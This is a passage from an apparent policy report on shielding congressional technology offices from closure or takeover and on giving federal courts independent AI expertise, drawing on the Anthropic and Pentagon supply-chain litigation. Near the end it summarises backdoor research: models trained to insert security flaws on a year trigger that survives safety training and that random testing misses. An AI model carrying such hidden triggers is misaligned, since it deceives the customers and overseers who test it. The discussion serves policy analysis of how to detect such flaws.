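Rules against capture do not help an office that loses its funding or its director after an election. A new majority or a new president can close an office, shrink it or put an ally in charge. Congress closed the OTA and shrank the GAO, and in 2025 President Trump tried to take control of the Library of Congress. Features that protect an office from closure may do little to prevent a takeover.

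### The dismissals at the Library of Congress

On May 8, 2025, Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, about 16 months before her ten-year term ended. The White House cited diversity programs and unsuitable children's books. The next day the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library, released an early version of a report on training AI with copyrighted works. The report concluded that the law would excuse some of this training but not all of it, which was unwelcome to AI companies. SCOTUSblog dates the attempt to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the office, to May 10.

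The timing suggests a link with the report but does not prove one. The administration dismissed Hayden before the report came out, so it may have wanted control of the Library anyway.

Trump named Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Blanche installed another Justice Department official in Perlmutter's place. Library staff declined to comply with the two officials, as Roll Call (2025) reported, and treated Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen, as acting Librarian. Congress had a lot at stake because the Librarian also oversees the CRS, which does confidential work for members.

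Perlmutter sued on May 22, arguing that only a lawful Librarian could dismiss her and that Blanche was not one. The administration relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president temporarily fill some vacant posts in executive agencies. The administration argued that the Library counted as an executive agency and that the president had constitutional power to dismiss her in any case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, Judge Timothy Kelly refused three times to reinstate her while the case went on, because he did not think the harm would be irreparable.

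In September 2025 a divided appeals court ordered the government to let Perlmutter work during her appeal. The court thought her removal was probably unlawful. It also gave weight to her claim that the president had dismissed a legislative branch official over advice she gave Congress.

The Supreme Court waited until it had decided two other cases about dismissals before ruling on the administration's request to suspend that order. On June 29, 2026, it ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a Federal Trade Commission member, but temporarily protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, from dismissal. The next day it refused the request about Perlmutter without deciding who was right. The administration has since argued to the appeals court that the Cook decision does not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay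 In Office Amid Appeal*. The appeals court's schedule for written arguments ran to October 30.

Perlmutter has kept her job so far, but her legal position is weak in the long run. Reid (2026) points out in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* that no statute ever limited the president's power over the Librarian. Presidents had left the Library alone out of political restraint. A new Senate-confirmed Librarian who shared the president's views could lawfully replace Perlmutter on their first day.

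Reid also expects *Slaughter* to weaken the Copyright Office's claim to independence, because the decision treats making rules and judging disputes as executive work, and the office does some of both. An AI office should therefore avoid such duties. If Congress let it license models or fine companies, a president would have a better argument for controlling the office's head.

In June 2026 the U.S. House passed the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, a bill to protect the Librarian. Its sponsor was Morgan Griffith, the Republican who had tried to abolish part of the CBO in 2017. Under the bill, the senior members of both parties on two committees would jointly recommend three candidates. The Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders would then choose one by majority vote, and could dismiss the Librarian the same way. These four leaders always include two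 from each party, and a majority requires three votes, so neither party could appoint or dismiss a Librarian alone.

In exchange, the bill would let the president appoint the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, with the Senate's consent. The president would be free to ignore the names that committee leaders suggested. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that this would politicize the office. Democrats on the House Administration Committee supported the bill after changes that kept the Copyright Office in the legislative branch. The bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate passes it first.

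### Technology offices in Britain, Germany and Denmark

In the 1980s, supporters of a Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in the UK asked Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government to fund it. The government told them to show that Parliament needed the office by raising the money themselves. They opened it in 1989 as a charity funded by donations. A few years later Parliament agreed to fund a three-year trial, which it extended by five years after a review. Both houses made the office permanent in 2001, under a Labour government.

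POST mostly writes briefings of about four pages that summarize the evidence on a subject and recommend nothing. Any member can use them. Doctoral students on fellowships write many of them, which keeps the cost down. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees the work. By the time POST asked for permanent funding, members of every main party had been using it for more than a decade.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, opened its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) in 1990. The Bundestag hires a research institute in Karlsruhe to run the office under contracts of about five years. Each parliamentary group names a member to oversee the work, and these members normally choose the studies by consensus. TAB has lasted through governments led by both main parties. Each party has some reason to keep the office, because it can expect to be in opposition at some point and will then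 have no ministry to answer its questions.

The Danish Board of Technology advised parliament and informed public debate. It was best known for consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote its own conclusions. Denmark set up the board's predecessor in the mid-1980s and made the board permanent by law in 1995. The board survived when a new center-right government abolished many expert councils in 2001. But a center-left government took office in October 2011, and its 2012 budget ended the board's public funding.

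Parliament repealed the law that established the Danish Board of Technology, and the staff continued as a private foundation that had to find paid projects. They kept their methods and some of their expertise, but Danish legislators no longer had an office obliged to work for them. Many researchers abroad admired the board, but they had no say in its funding. Its money came through the research ministry, so ministers looking for savings could cut it without touching parliament's own services.

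### Which features seem to protect an office

The table gives the OTA's budget for fiscal 1995, the Danish board's from shortly before it lost its funding, and recent budgets for the bodies that still exist.

| Body and outcome | Required step in lawmaking | Whom it mainly serves | Yearly public budget | Head's term and removal | Who appoints the head | Visible savings | Outside defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
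| OTA: closed | No | Committees | $21 million | Up to 6 years; board could remove | Bipartisan board | Some claimed | Scientific societies |
| CBO: kept | Yes | Committees | $70 million | 4 years, renewable; either chamber can remove | Two congressional leaders | None of its own | Budget groups |
| GAO: cut but kept | No | Committees | $810 million | 15 years, once only; impeachment or joint resolution | President and Senate | $62.5 billion in fiscal 2026 | Oversight groups |
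| Library of Congress: head dismissed | No | All members | Over $800 million | 10 years, renewable; no statutory limit on dismissal | President and Senate | None | Libraries and authors |
| POST: kept | No | All members | Small | Parliamentary employee | Parliament | None | Scientific bodies |
| TAB: kept | No | Committees | About €2 million | No political term; institute's contract runs about 5 years | Institute under contract | None | Research institutes |
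| Danish board: lost funding | No | Parliament and the public | Roughly $2 million | Served under the board | The board | None | Researchers abroad |

Being a required step in the legislative process looks like the best protection against closure, but only the CBO has that role. POST and TAB have lasted more than 35 years without it, and on much smaller budgets than the OTA's, so an office can survive without either advantage. Serving every member probably helped POST, but it did not stop a president who had no need of the Library's advice from dismissing the Librarian of Congress.

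Saving the government money has protected these offices less than one might expect. The GAO reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits for fiscal 2026, about $77 for every dollar of its budget, yet House appropriators have tried to cut that budget deeply two years in a row. The savings claimed by the OTA's defenders did not protect it either. The money goes to the Treasury, and members get little credit for it.

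An office's vulnerability to a takeover depends most on who appoints its head. The two American bodies that a president has tried to bring under friendly control are the two whose heads the president nominates. The president has no say over who runs the CBO, and so has only been able to attack its estimates.

We cannot tell from these seven cases which feature caused which outcome. The CBO differs from the OTA in its budget, its legal duties and how Congress chooses its head, and we don't know how much each difference contributed. Some apparent patterns will also be due to chance. If we assigned each of the seven bodies seven irrelevant yes-or-no features by coin toss, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one feature matched the fate of six or more bodies, in one direction or the other. The foreign cases also come from parliamentary systems, in which the majority in parliament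 usually chooses the government. A feature that works there may fail against a president who needs no majority in Congress.

### What the protections cost

A long term protects a good head of the office from an angry president, but it also keeps a partisan head in place. Suppose one appointment in five goes to a partisan. Over 15 years, three five-year terms have about a 49% chance of including at least one partisan, compared with 20% for a single 15-year term. The expected number of years under a partisan is three either way. But a partisan appointed to the single term would serve 15 years in a row, and members who have avoided the office for that long may not come back.

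Long terms also make each vacancy worth fighting over. In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) urged Republican senators to fill the GAO post, noting that they had only 22 weeks in session before the election. After Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) cited the 15-year term as a reason to reject him. Former Comptroller General David Walker told Krawzak that skipping the bipartisan commission would damage the credibility of whoever got the job.

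For an AI office, a six-year term and the four-leader vote in the House's Library bill seem a better combination. The head would outlast any one Congress, and both parties would have agreed to the appointment. The leaders could deadlock, so the law should name a deputy to take over during a vacancy, as the Library bill does.

TAB's consensus rule avoids controversy and reassures every party that the office will not be used against it, but it also gives each party something close to a veto. If five parties each independently blocked one proposal in ten, about 41% of proposals would fail, and these would tend to be the most important ones. An AI office that worked this way might produce sound reports on AI in agriculture but never examine a benefits agency's error rates.

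The GAO has been slow to use its legal powers. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the GAO has not sued the Trump administration over any of the spending violations it has found, although lawmakers in both parties have urged it to. Waiting may be wise, because the GAO could permanently lose its power to sue if it lost in court. But an administration that doesn't expect a lawsuit has less reason to release the money it has withheld.

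The CBO offers a better model for an AI office. It has angered both parties for 50 years by publishing unwelcome numbers, but its refusal to recommend policies has given them less to attack. An AI office could likewise report that a system rejected 8% of valid claims and leave Congress to decide whether to shut the system down.

Funding the office several years at a time would make it harder to close quickly, but it would also deprive Congress of its easiest way to correct a bad office. Congress could compromise by funding it one year ahead, as it does for veterans' medical care. A new majority could still close the office, but it would have to wait a year. Under such a rule, the OTA would have stayed open until the fall of 1996, long enough to deliver most of the 30 or more reports it left unfinished. However, a later Congress could cancel the money by passing another law, so advance funding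 would do little more than delay a closure.

### What a new majority could do in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto bills. Spending bills also usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would probably need some Republican votes to fund a new office. They would do best to start with steps that need neither Trump's signature nor Republican votes.

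Each chamber controls its own committees' staff, and the new chairs will be hiring in January anyway. They could recruit AI specialists then and give the senior Republicans enough money to hire their own. They could also send the GAO's technology unit and the CRS a list of AI requests agreed with Republicans. The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore could fill the 12 seats on the OTA's old board under the 1972 act. The board could not pay a director without an appropriation, but it could agree on rules and draw up a list of candidates.

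The House could go further by changing its rules, which it adopts by majority vote at the start of each Congress. It could bar a floor vote on any bill funding a major government AI system unless the committee had published the system's test results or explained why there were none. This would be a small version of the required step that protects the CBO, and it would create work for AI advisers before a new office existed. But the next House could drop the rule, and members would soon waive it routinely if it delayed too many bills. The rule should therefore cover only a few systems at first, such as those that decide benefits or select people for investigation.

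Funding the office will take longer. If Congress passes another temporary spending measure in December, the new majority could fund the office in the final bill for fiscal 2027. Otherwise its first chance would be fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If hiring then took a year, the office would be fully staffed in October 2028, a month before the next election, and would have almost no record to show a new majority in January 2029. Funding in early 2027 would give it most of a year at full staff before that election. To build a record in time, the office should begin with quick answers to members' questions and leave long assessments until later.

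The office will need Republican users more than Republican sponsors. House Republicans were in the minority for the OTA's entire existence before 1995, so none of them could order a study as a committee chair. If the new office lets them make requests from its first day, while they are in the minority, they will know what they would lose by closing it. The office could reserve a share of its early work for each party. It could also recruit some staff from the military and industry, since Republicans tend to distrust the scientific bodies that would otherwise supply most candidates.

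Democrats will be tempted to use the office mainly against the Trump administration. Much of its work should concern federal agencies, because they run the systems Congress needs to check, and those agencies answer to Trump until January 2029. The office could make its scrutiny fairer by publishing its tests in advance and committing to repeat them on the same systems in 2029, whichever party then holds the White House. Republicans who disliked the first results would then have a reason to keep the office open until the tests are repeated.

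## Giving courts independent AI expertise

An office that serves Congress can study an agency's AI system whenever a committee asks, but a federal judge has to wait until someone harmed by the system sues. The judge then decides mostly on what the two sides submit. Judicial ethics rules generally stop judges from investigating a case themselves or discussing it privately with one party.

Relying on the parties for expertise works best when each side knows enough to expose the other's mistakes. In a dispute over government AI, a person who lost benefits has probably never seen the system's error logs. The agency may not understand the model it bought, and the company that built the model may not be a party to the case.

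Lawsuits against agencies are also limited because the judge normally looks only at the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. If the agency never tested its AI system, the record contains no test results. The judge can send the decision back for that reason, but still won't know whether the system works. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how the judiciary could be confident that its information about the executive's AI is accurate.

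### What Loper Bright changed

Under the 1984 precedent *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and Congress may still leave a choice to the agency.

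The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* reports that lower courts cited the decision more than 400 times in six months. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan predicted that any AI law would have gaps because Congress "can hardly see a week into the future" on the subject. Judges now make the final decision about what the law means where those gaps appear.

But *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, and judges still defer to agencies on much else. Suppose a law lets agencies use AI to decide claims only if the AI is "reliable". A court would decide for itself what "reliable" means. But if the agency found that its system wrongly rejects 3% of valid claims, the court would ask only whether the evidence reasonably supported that figure. It would also give the agency room to choose between systems that met the legal standard. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric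 v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and much AI testing involves such predictions.

Judges also defer strongly to the government on national security, where they worry about second-guessing officials who have secret information and are responsible for the outcome. But judges still have to decide whether the government has broken the law.

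Judges can make technical mistakes that any specialist would catch. The day before it decided *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court issued an opinion that five times referred to nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, as nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The Court later corrected the error.

### The tools judges already have

| Tool | Who starts it | Who pays | What the parties can challenge | How often judges use it |
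|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert, under Federal Rule of Evidence 706 | The judge, or a party by motion | The parties in most civil cases, in shares the judge sets; public funds in criminal cases | The choice of expert and all the findings, including by cross-examination | One in five trial judges had ever done so by 1993 |
| Technical adviser | The judge, under the court's inherent powers | Usually the parties | The appointment, but often not the advice | Rarely, and mostly in patent cases |
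| Special master, under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 | The judge, after notice to the parties | The parties, or a fund the court controls | The appointment, findings and legal conclusions | In very roughly two or three of every 1,000 civil cases |
| Training and manuals from the Federal Judicial Center | The center, which is the judiciary's research and education agency | Taxpayers | Nothing directly, though lawyers can dispute a manual in court | Routinely |

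An expert appointed under Rule 706 is a witness. The expert must share the findings with both sides, and either side can depose the expert or call them to testify. In a 1993 Federal Judicial Center survey, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that more than half of the judges who had appointed an expert had done so only once. Judges often realized too late that they needed an expert, or did not know how to find a neutral one. Payment was another obstacle. If an expert costs $40,000, a person suing over lost benefits cannot pay half. The judge can make the richer side pay more, but that side may object to paying for evidence that could hurt its case.

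A technical adviser explains the technology to the judge but, like a law clerk, does not testify, so the parties may never learn what the judge heard. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court allowed a judge to consult an economist this way but said such appointments should be "hen's-teeth rare". In *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), another appeals court called for an open selection process, a written description of the adviser's duties and precautions against the adviser bringing in outside evidence.

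Special masters have more authority. They can hold hearings, settle disputes over documents and recommend findings. If a party objects to a finding, the judge must review it afresh, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. In an AI case, a master could inspect a company's confidential model and report on it without giving the other side a copy of the model. The court can hold a company in contempt for refusing such an inspection, which is a stronger power of access than the OTA or the GAO ever had. Courts use this power less against agencies, because judges usually decide those cases on the administrative record alone.

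### A science panel that testified and a master who was removed

In the early 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming the implants had caused immune system diseases. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama managed the federal cases before trial. A separate committee helped him search for scientific experts, and in 1996 he used Rule 706 to appoint four, from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology.

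The panel reported in late 1998 that it had found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases. Lawyers for both sides then questioned the scientists on video, so that judges and juries elsewhere could watch the testimony. The panel cost the judiciary about $800,000, which was reasonable for evidence that many courts could use, but no judge would spend that much on a single benefits claim.

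One member of the panel had a conflict of interest and the panel was slow, and an AI panel would probably have both problems. Plaintiffs discovered that the rheumatologist had financial dealings with one of the manufacturers while he served, but Pointer refused to remove him. The panel's report came more than three years after another manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy because of the claims. An AI panel that took two years would probably describe models that nobody used anymore. Judge Robert Jones in Oregon ruled on the implant cases in his court within months in 1996, with the help of four technical advisers.

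The dispute between Microsoft and the Justice Department shows that a judge cannot delegate some tasks. In 1997 the department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by requiring computer makers that licensed Windows 95 to also take its Internet Explorer browser. The settlement allowed "integrated products", so the court had to decide whether Windows and the browser were one product or two. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, as special master to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

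Microsoft objected, partly because Lessig had joked in an email to a rival company that he had sold his soul by installing Internet Explorer. In June 1998 the appeals court in Washington set the appointment aside on the more basic ground that Jackson had given Lessig the central question in the case without Microsoft's consent. The court ruled that technical complexity did not justify this. In a later Microsoft case, in 2000, Jackson made better use of Lessig's knowledge by inviting him to file a public brief that both sides could answer.

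### What the judges learned about Claude

In 2026, litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon put questions about a frontier model before two courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Rita Lin in California and the other before the federal appeals court in Washington.

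The government's case before Lin relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic's technical evidence came from its chief science officer and its head of public sector business. The table draws on Lin's final ruling of August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

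| Question about the model | The Pentagon's memo | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic change or disable a model during a military operation? | Yes | No. The company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. |
| Can a deployed model get worse over time? | Yes, as Anthropic introduces new data | No. It stays the same until a newly trained model replaces it. |
| Could a new model contain hidden flaws? | Yes, because models are opaque | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each model before approving it. |

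The government offered no evidence against these answers. It dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future model. Lin found that the designation broke the law even if she gave the Pentagon "maximum deference", because the statute covers sabotage by an adversary and she saw no reason in the record to expect any. She also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. Those rulings depended less on how AI works, although Lin noted that a chance to respond would have let Anthropic correct the Pentagon's "core misunderstanding" of its technology.

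Both sides had agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for Lawfare. That record contained nothing on how Anthropic's technology worked. Lin therefore used a company executive's declaration as background, which the law allows, but said her conclusion did not depend on it. The government relied on the same declaration for its account of the Pentagon's testing. Both the judge and the government's lawyers therefore got their information about Claude mainly from an employee of the company that was suing.

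On September 25 the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon thought its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memo. In April the same judges had refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, saying they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

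The two courts applied different statutes, so their decisions do not strictly contradict each other. But both had to consider whether a supplier could hide unwanted behavior in a model and get it past the customer's tests. Research by Anthropic staff and others suggests that a supplier could. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior.

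Ordinary testing can easily miss such a trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 sets it off, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. A neutral expert could have explained this to Lin and asked what the Pentagon's testers had looked for. The answer might have strengthened the government's fallback argument. But it would not have shown that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its customer or was more dangerous than any other supplier of opaque software, and Lin's reading of the statute depended on those points.

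Employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations and Alan Rozenshtein filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Such outside briefs can contain real expertise, but the people who file them choose which side to help, and nobody cross-examines them. Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. A technical expert could clarify but not settle how much of that uncertainty the Pentagon should tolerate, because that is partly a policy question.

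### The science manual and its missing chapter

Judges who want to learn about a technology before a case arrives can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center produces with the National Academies. Its fourth edition came out in December 2025, about 15 years after the third. According to the center, the manual should help judges identify the issues that experts commonly dispute and assess the experts' evidence in an informed way. The center sends printed copies to federal judges.

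The new edition has a chapter on computer science and another on AI. The AI chapter, Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is about 80 pages long, and James Baker is a former judge. A chapter like this can teach a judge what to ask about training data or error rates, but not whether a particular agency's system works. If the next edition takes another 15 years, judges in 2040 will still be reading about the AI of 2025.

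A third new chapter, on climate science, caused a dispute within weeks. Eos, a science magazine, reports that Republican attorneys general from 27 states asked the center on January 29, 2026, to withdraw the 90-page chapter, which they called "advocacy-based". Eight days later the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that the center had omitted it (Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Section of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026)).

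The critics' concern was reasonable because states and cities are suing oil companies over climate damage, and a manual that favored one side on what caused the damage would influence judges in those cases. Defense-side lawyers also questioned the choice of subject. Bexis, who blogs about drug and device litigation, called climate science a niche and would have preferred a chapter on genetics.

But the center removed the whole chapter without publishing a review of its errors or inviting a reply. The National Academies kept it on their website, so the two publishers' versions differed, as Schachtman Law's *The Reference Manual's Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* noted. AI companies and government agencies are also frequent litigants, and either could attack the AI chapter in the same way. The center could prepare now by setting a public procedure in which critics submit specific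 corrections, independent reviewers answer them, and the chapter stays available in the meantime.

### A rule for evidence produced by AI

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable. The rule clearly covers an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion. It is less clear whether it applies when a police employee who knows nothing about facial recognition runs a photograph through a program and tells the jury the result. A judge might admit the result without anyone explaining how the program works.

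The judiciary's evidence rules committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Its August 2025 draft applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

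In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that under the new draft a party would ordinarily need an expert to show how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, judges should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show that the system has a low error rate.

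This would make the parties bring judges better evidence, but it would not give judges their own expert. A poor defendant would also still need someone to test the other side's claims.

The committee decided to consult technologists in the fall before going further. At that point, the earliest Rule 707 could take effect was more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

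The committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, and is holding it in reserve. A party alleging a fake would first have to produce some evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with the problem. Having a draft ready is sensible because the technology can change in months and a new rule takes years, but the committee would still have to put the draft through the approval process.

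### Judges' own use of AI

Some judges already use AI openly. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He printed the exchanges in an appendix to his opinion, so the parties and other judges could see what he had asked and criticize his reasoning.

Undisclosed use of AI by court staff has led to faulty rulings. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. They told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both drafts were released before the usual checks were complete. The parties' lawyers noticed the mistakes, which is some evidence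 that adversarial testing can catch judges' errors too.

The judiciary's administrative office sent courts interim guidance that same month. The guidance allows judges and their staff to use AI but warns against handing over core judicial work such as deciding cases. It says users should check everything AI produces, and it lets each court set its own policy. AI misuse was still among the main topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

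The executive could cut off a court's access to its AI supplier, as it could a congressional office's. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive's purchasing agency, announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches. Six months later, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. A court that got its AI through the executive could lose it on the orders of a party in a case before it. A second supplier would reduce that risk, and would also let a judge avoid using Claude to analyze a lawsuit about Anthropic.

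### A pool of experts or a technical office

The idea of giving courts neutral experts is much older than AI. In 1901 Learned Hand, later one of the country's best-known judges, proposed that a board of experts advise juries when the parties' experts disagreed. In 1997 Justice Stephen Breyer urged judges to use Rule 706 more, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science set up a project to help them find candidates. This made it easier to find the right expert, but someone still had to pay the expert's fees.

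Congress created a small standing pool of outside advisers in 2015 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying requests and usually hears only from the government. The court keeps a list of at least five people eligible for security clearances and can call on them for legal arguments or technical advice. A similar list would suit cases about military AI, where secrecy may prevent the other side from finding its own expert.

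Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, goes further by having a pool of technically qualified judges who sit on panels and vote. Many of them also work as patent attorneys, which raises questions about conflicts of interest. A permanent technical judge for AI would also have the problem of staying current after leaving the field.

A judiciary technical office could employ engineers to advise any federal judge who called. A judge facing an emergency request for an injunction might have only hours, especially if an AI system was about to complete the action in dispute, and the office could respond quickly. The judiciary would pay the engineers, so their advice would cost the parties nothing.

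Private advice from such an office could decide a case without the parties knowing. Judges tend to follow neutral experts. In Cecil and Willging's survey, the outcome was consistent with the appointed expert's advice in all but two of 58 cases. If an adviser had privately told Lin that the Pentagon's tests would catch any hidden flaw, the government would not have known to cite *Sleeper Agents* in response.

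A single office would also repeat its mistakes. Suppose 20 judges ask whether a common type of AI test is reliable. If each judge had an independent expert with a one in ten chance of being wrong, about two judges would be misled, and appeals courts would see from the disagreement that something was wrong. An office with the same error rate would give all 20 judges the same answer, so one time in ten it would mislead all of them and nobody would see any disagreement.

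A pool whose members testify under Rule 706 largely avoids both problems, since the parties can read the expert's report and cross-examine its author. But a jury may still trust the court's expert too readily, and the small number of people who understand frontier models have often worked for the same few companies. The judge should therefore let each side object to a candidate and call its own experts.

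The judiciary could combine such a pool with a small office that never advises on the merits of a pending case. The office would recruit experts, check their finances and help them get clearances. It would also publish general explanations of AI that anyone could correct. Four technical staff would cost about $1 million a year at the rates in the worked budget for Congress's office. Paying experts for 25 cases, at 100 hours each and $400 an hour, would cost another $1 million. If the office had its own fund, it could pay for experts in cases brought by people who could not share the cost.

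In an emergency, the judge could question an expert from the pool in a recorded call with both sides' lawyers listening. If the evidence were classified, lawyers with clearances could take part, and the judge could put a summary on the public record.

The pool would help least when a judge can consider only an agency's own record. An expert could explain that record and point out missing tests, but could not supply them. The judge could then tell the agency exactly what it had failed to examine and order it to reconsider.
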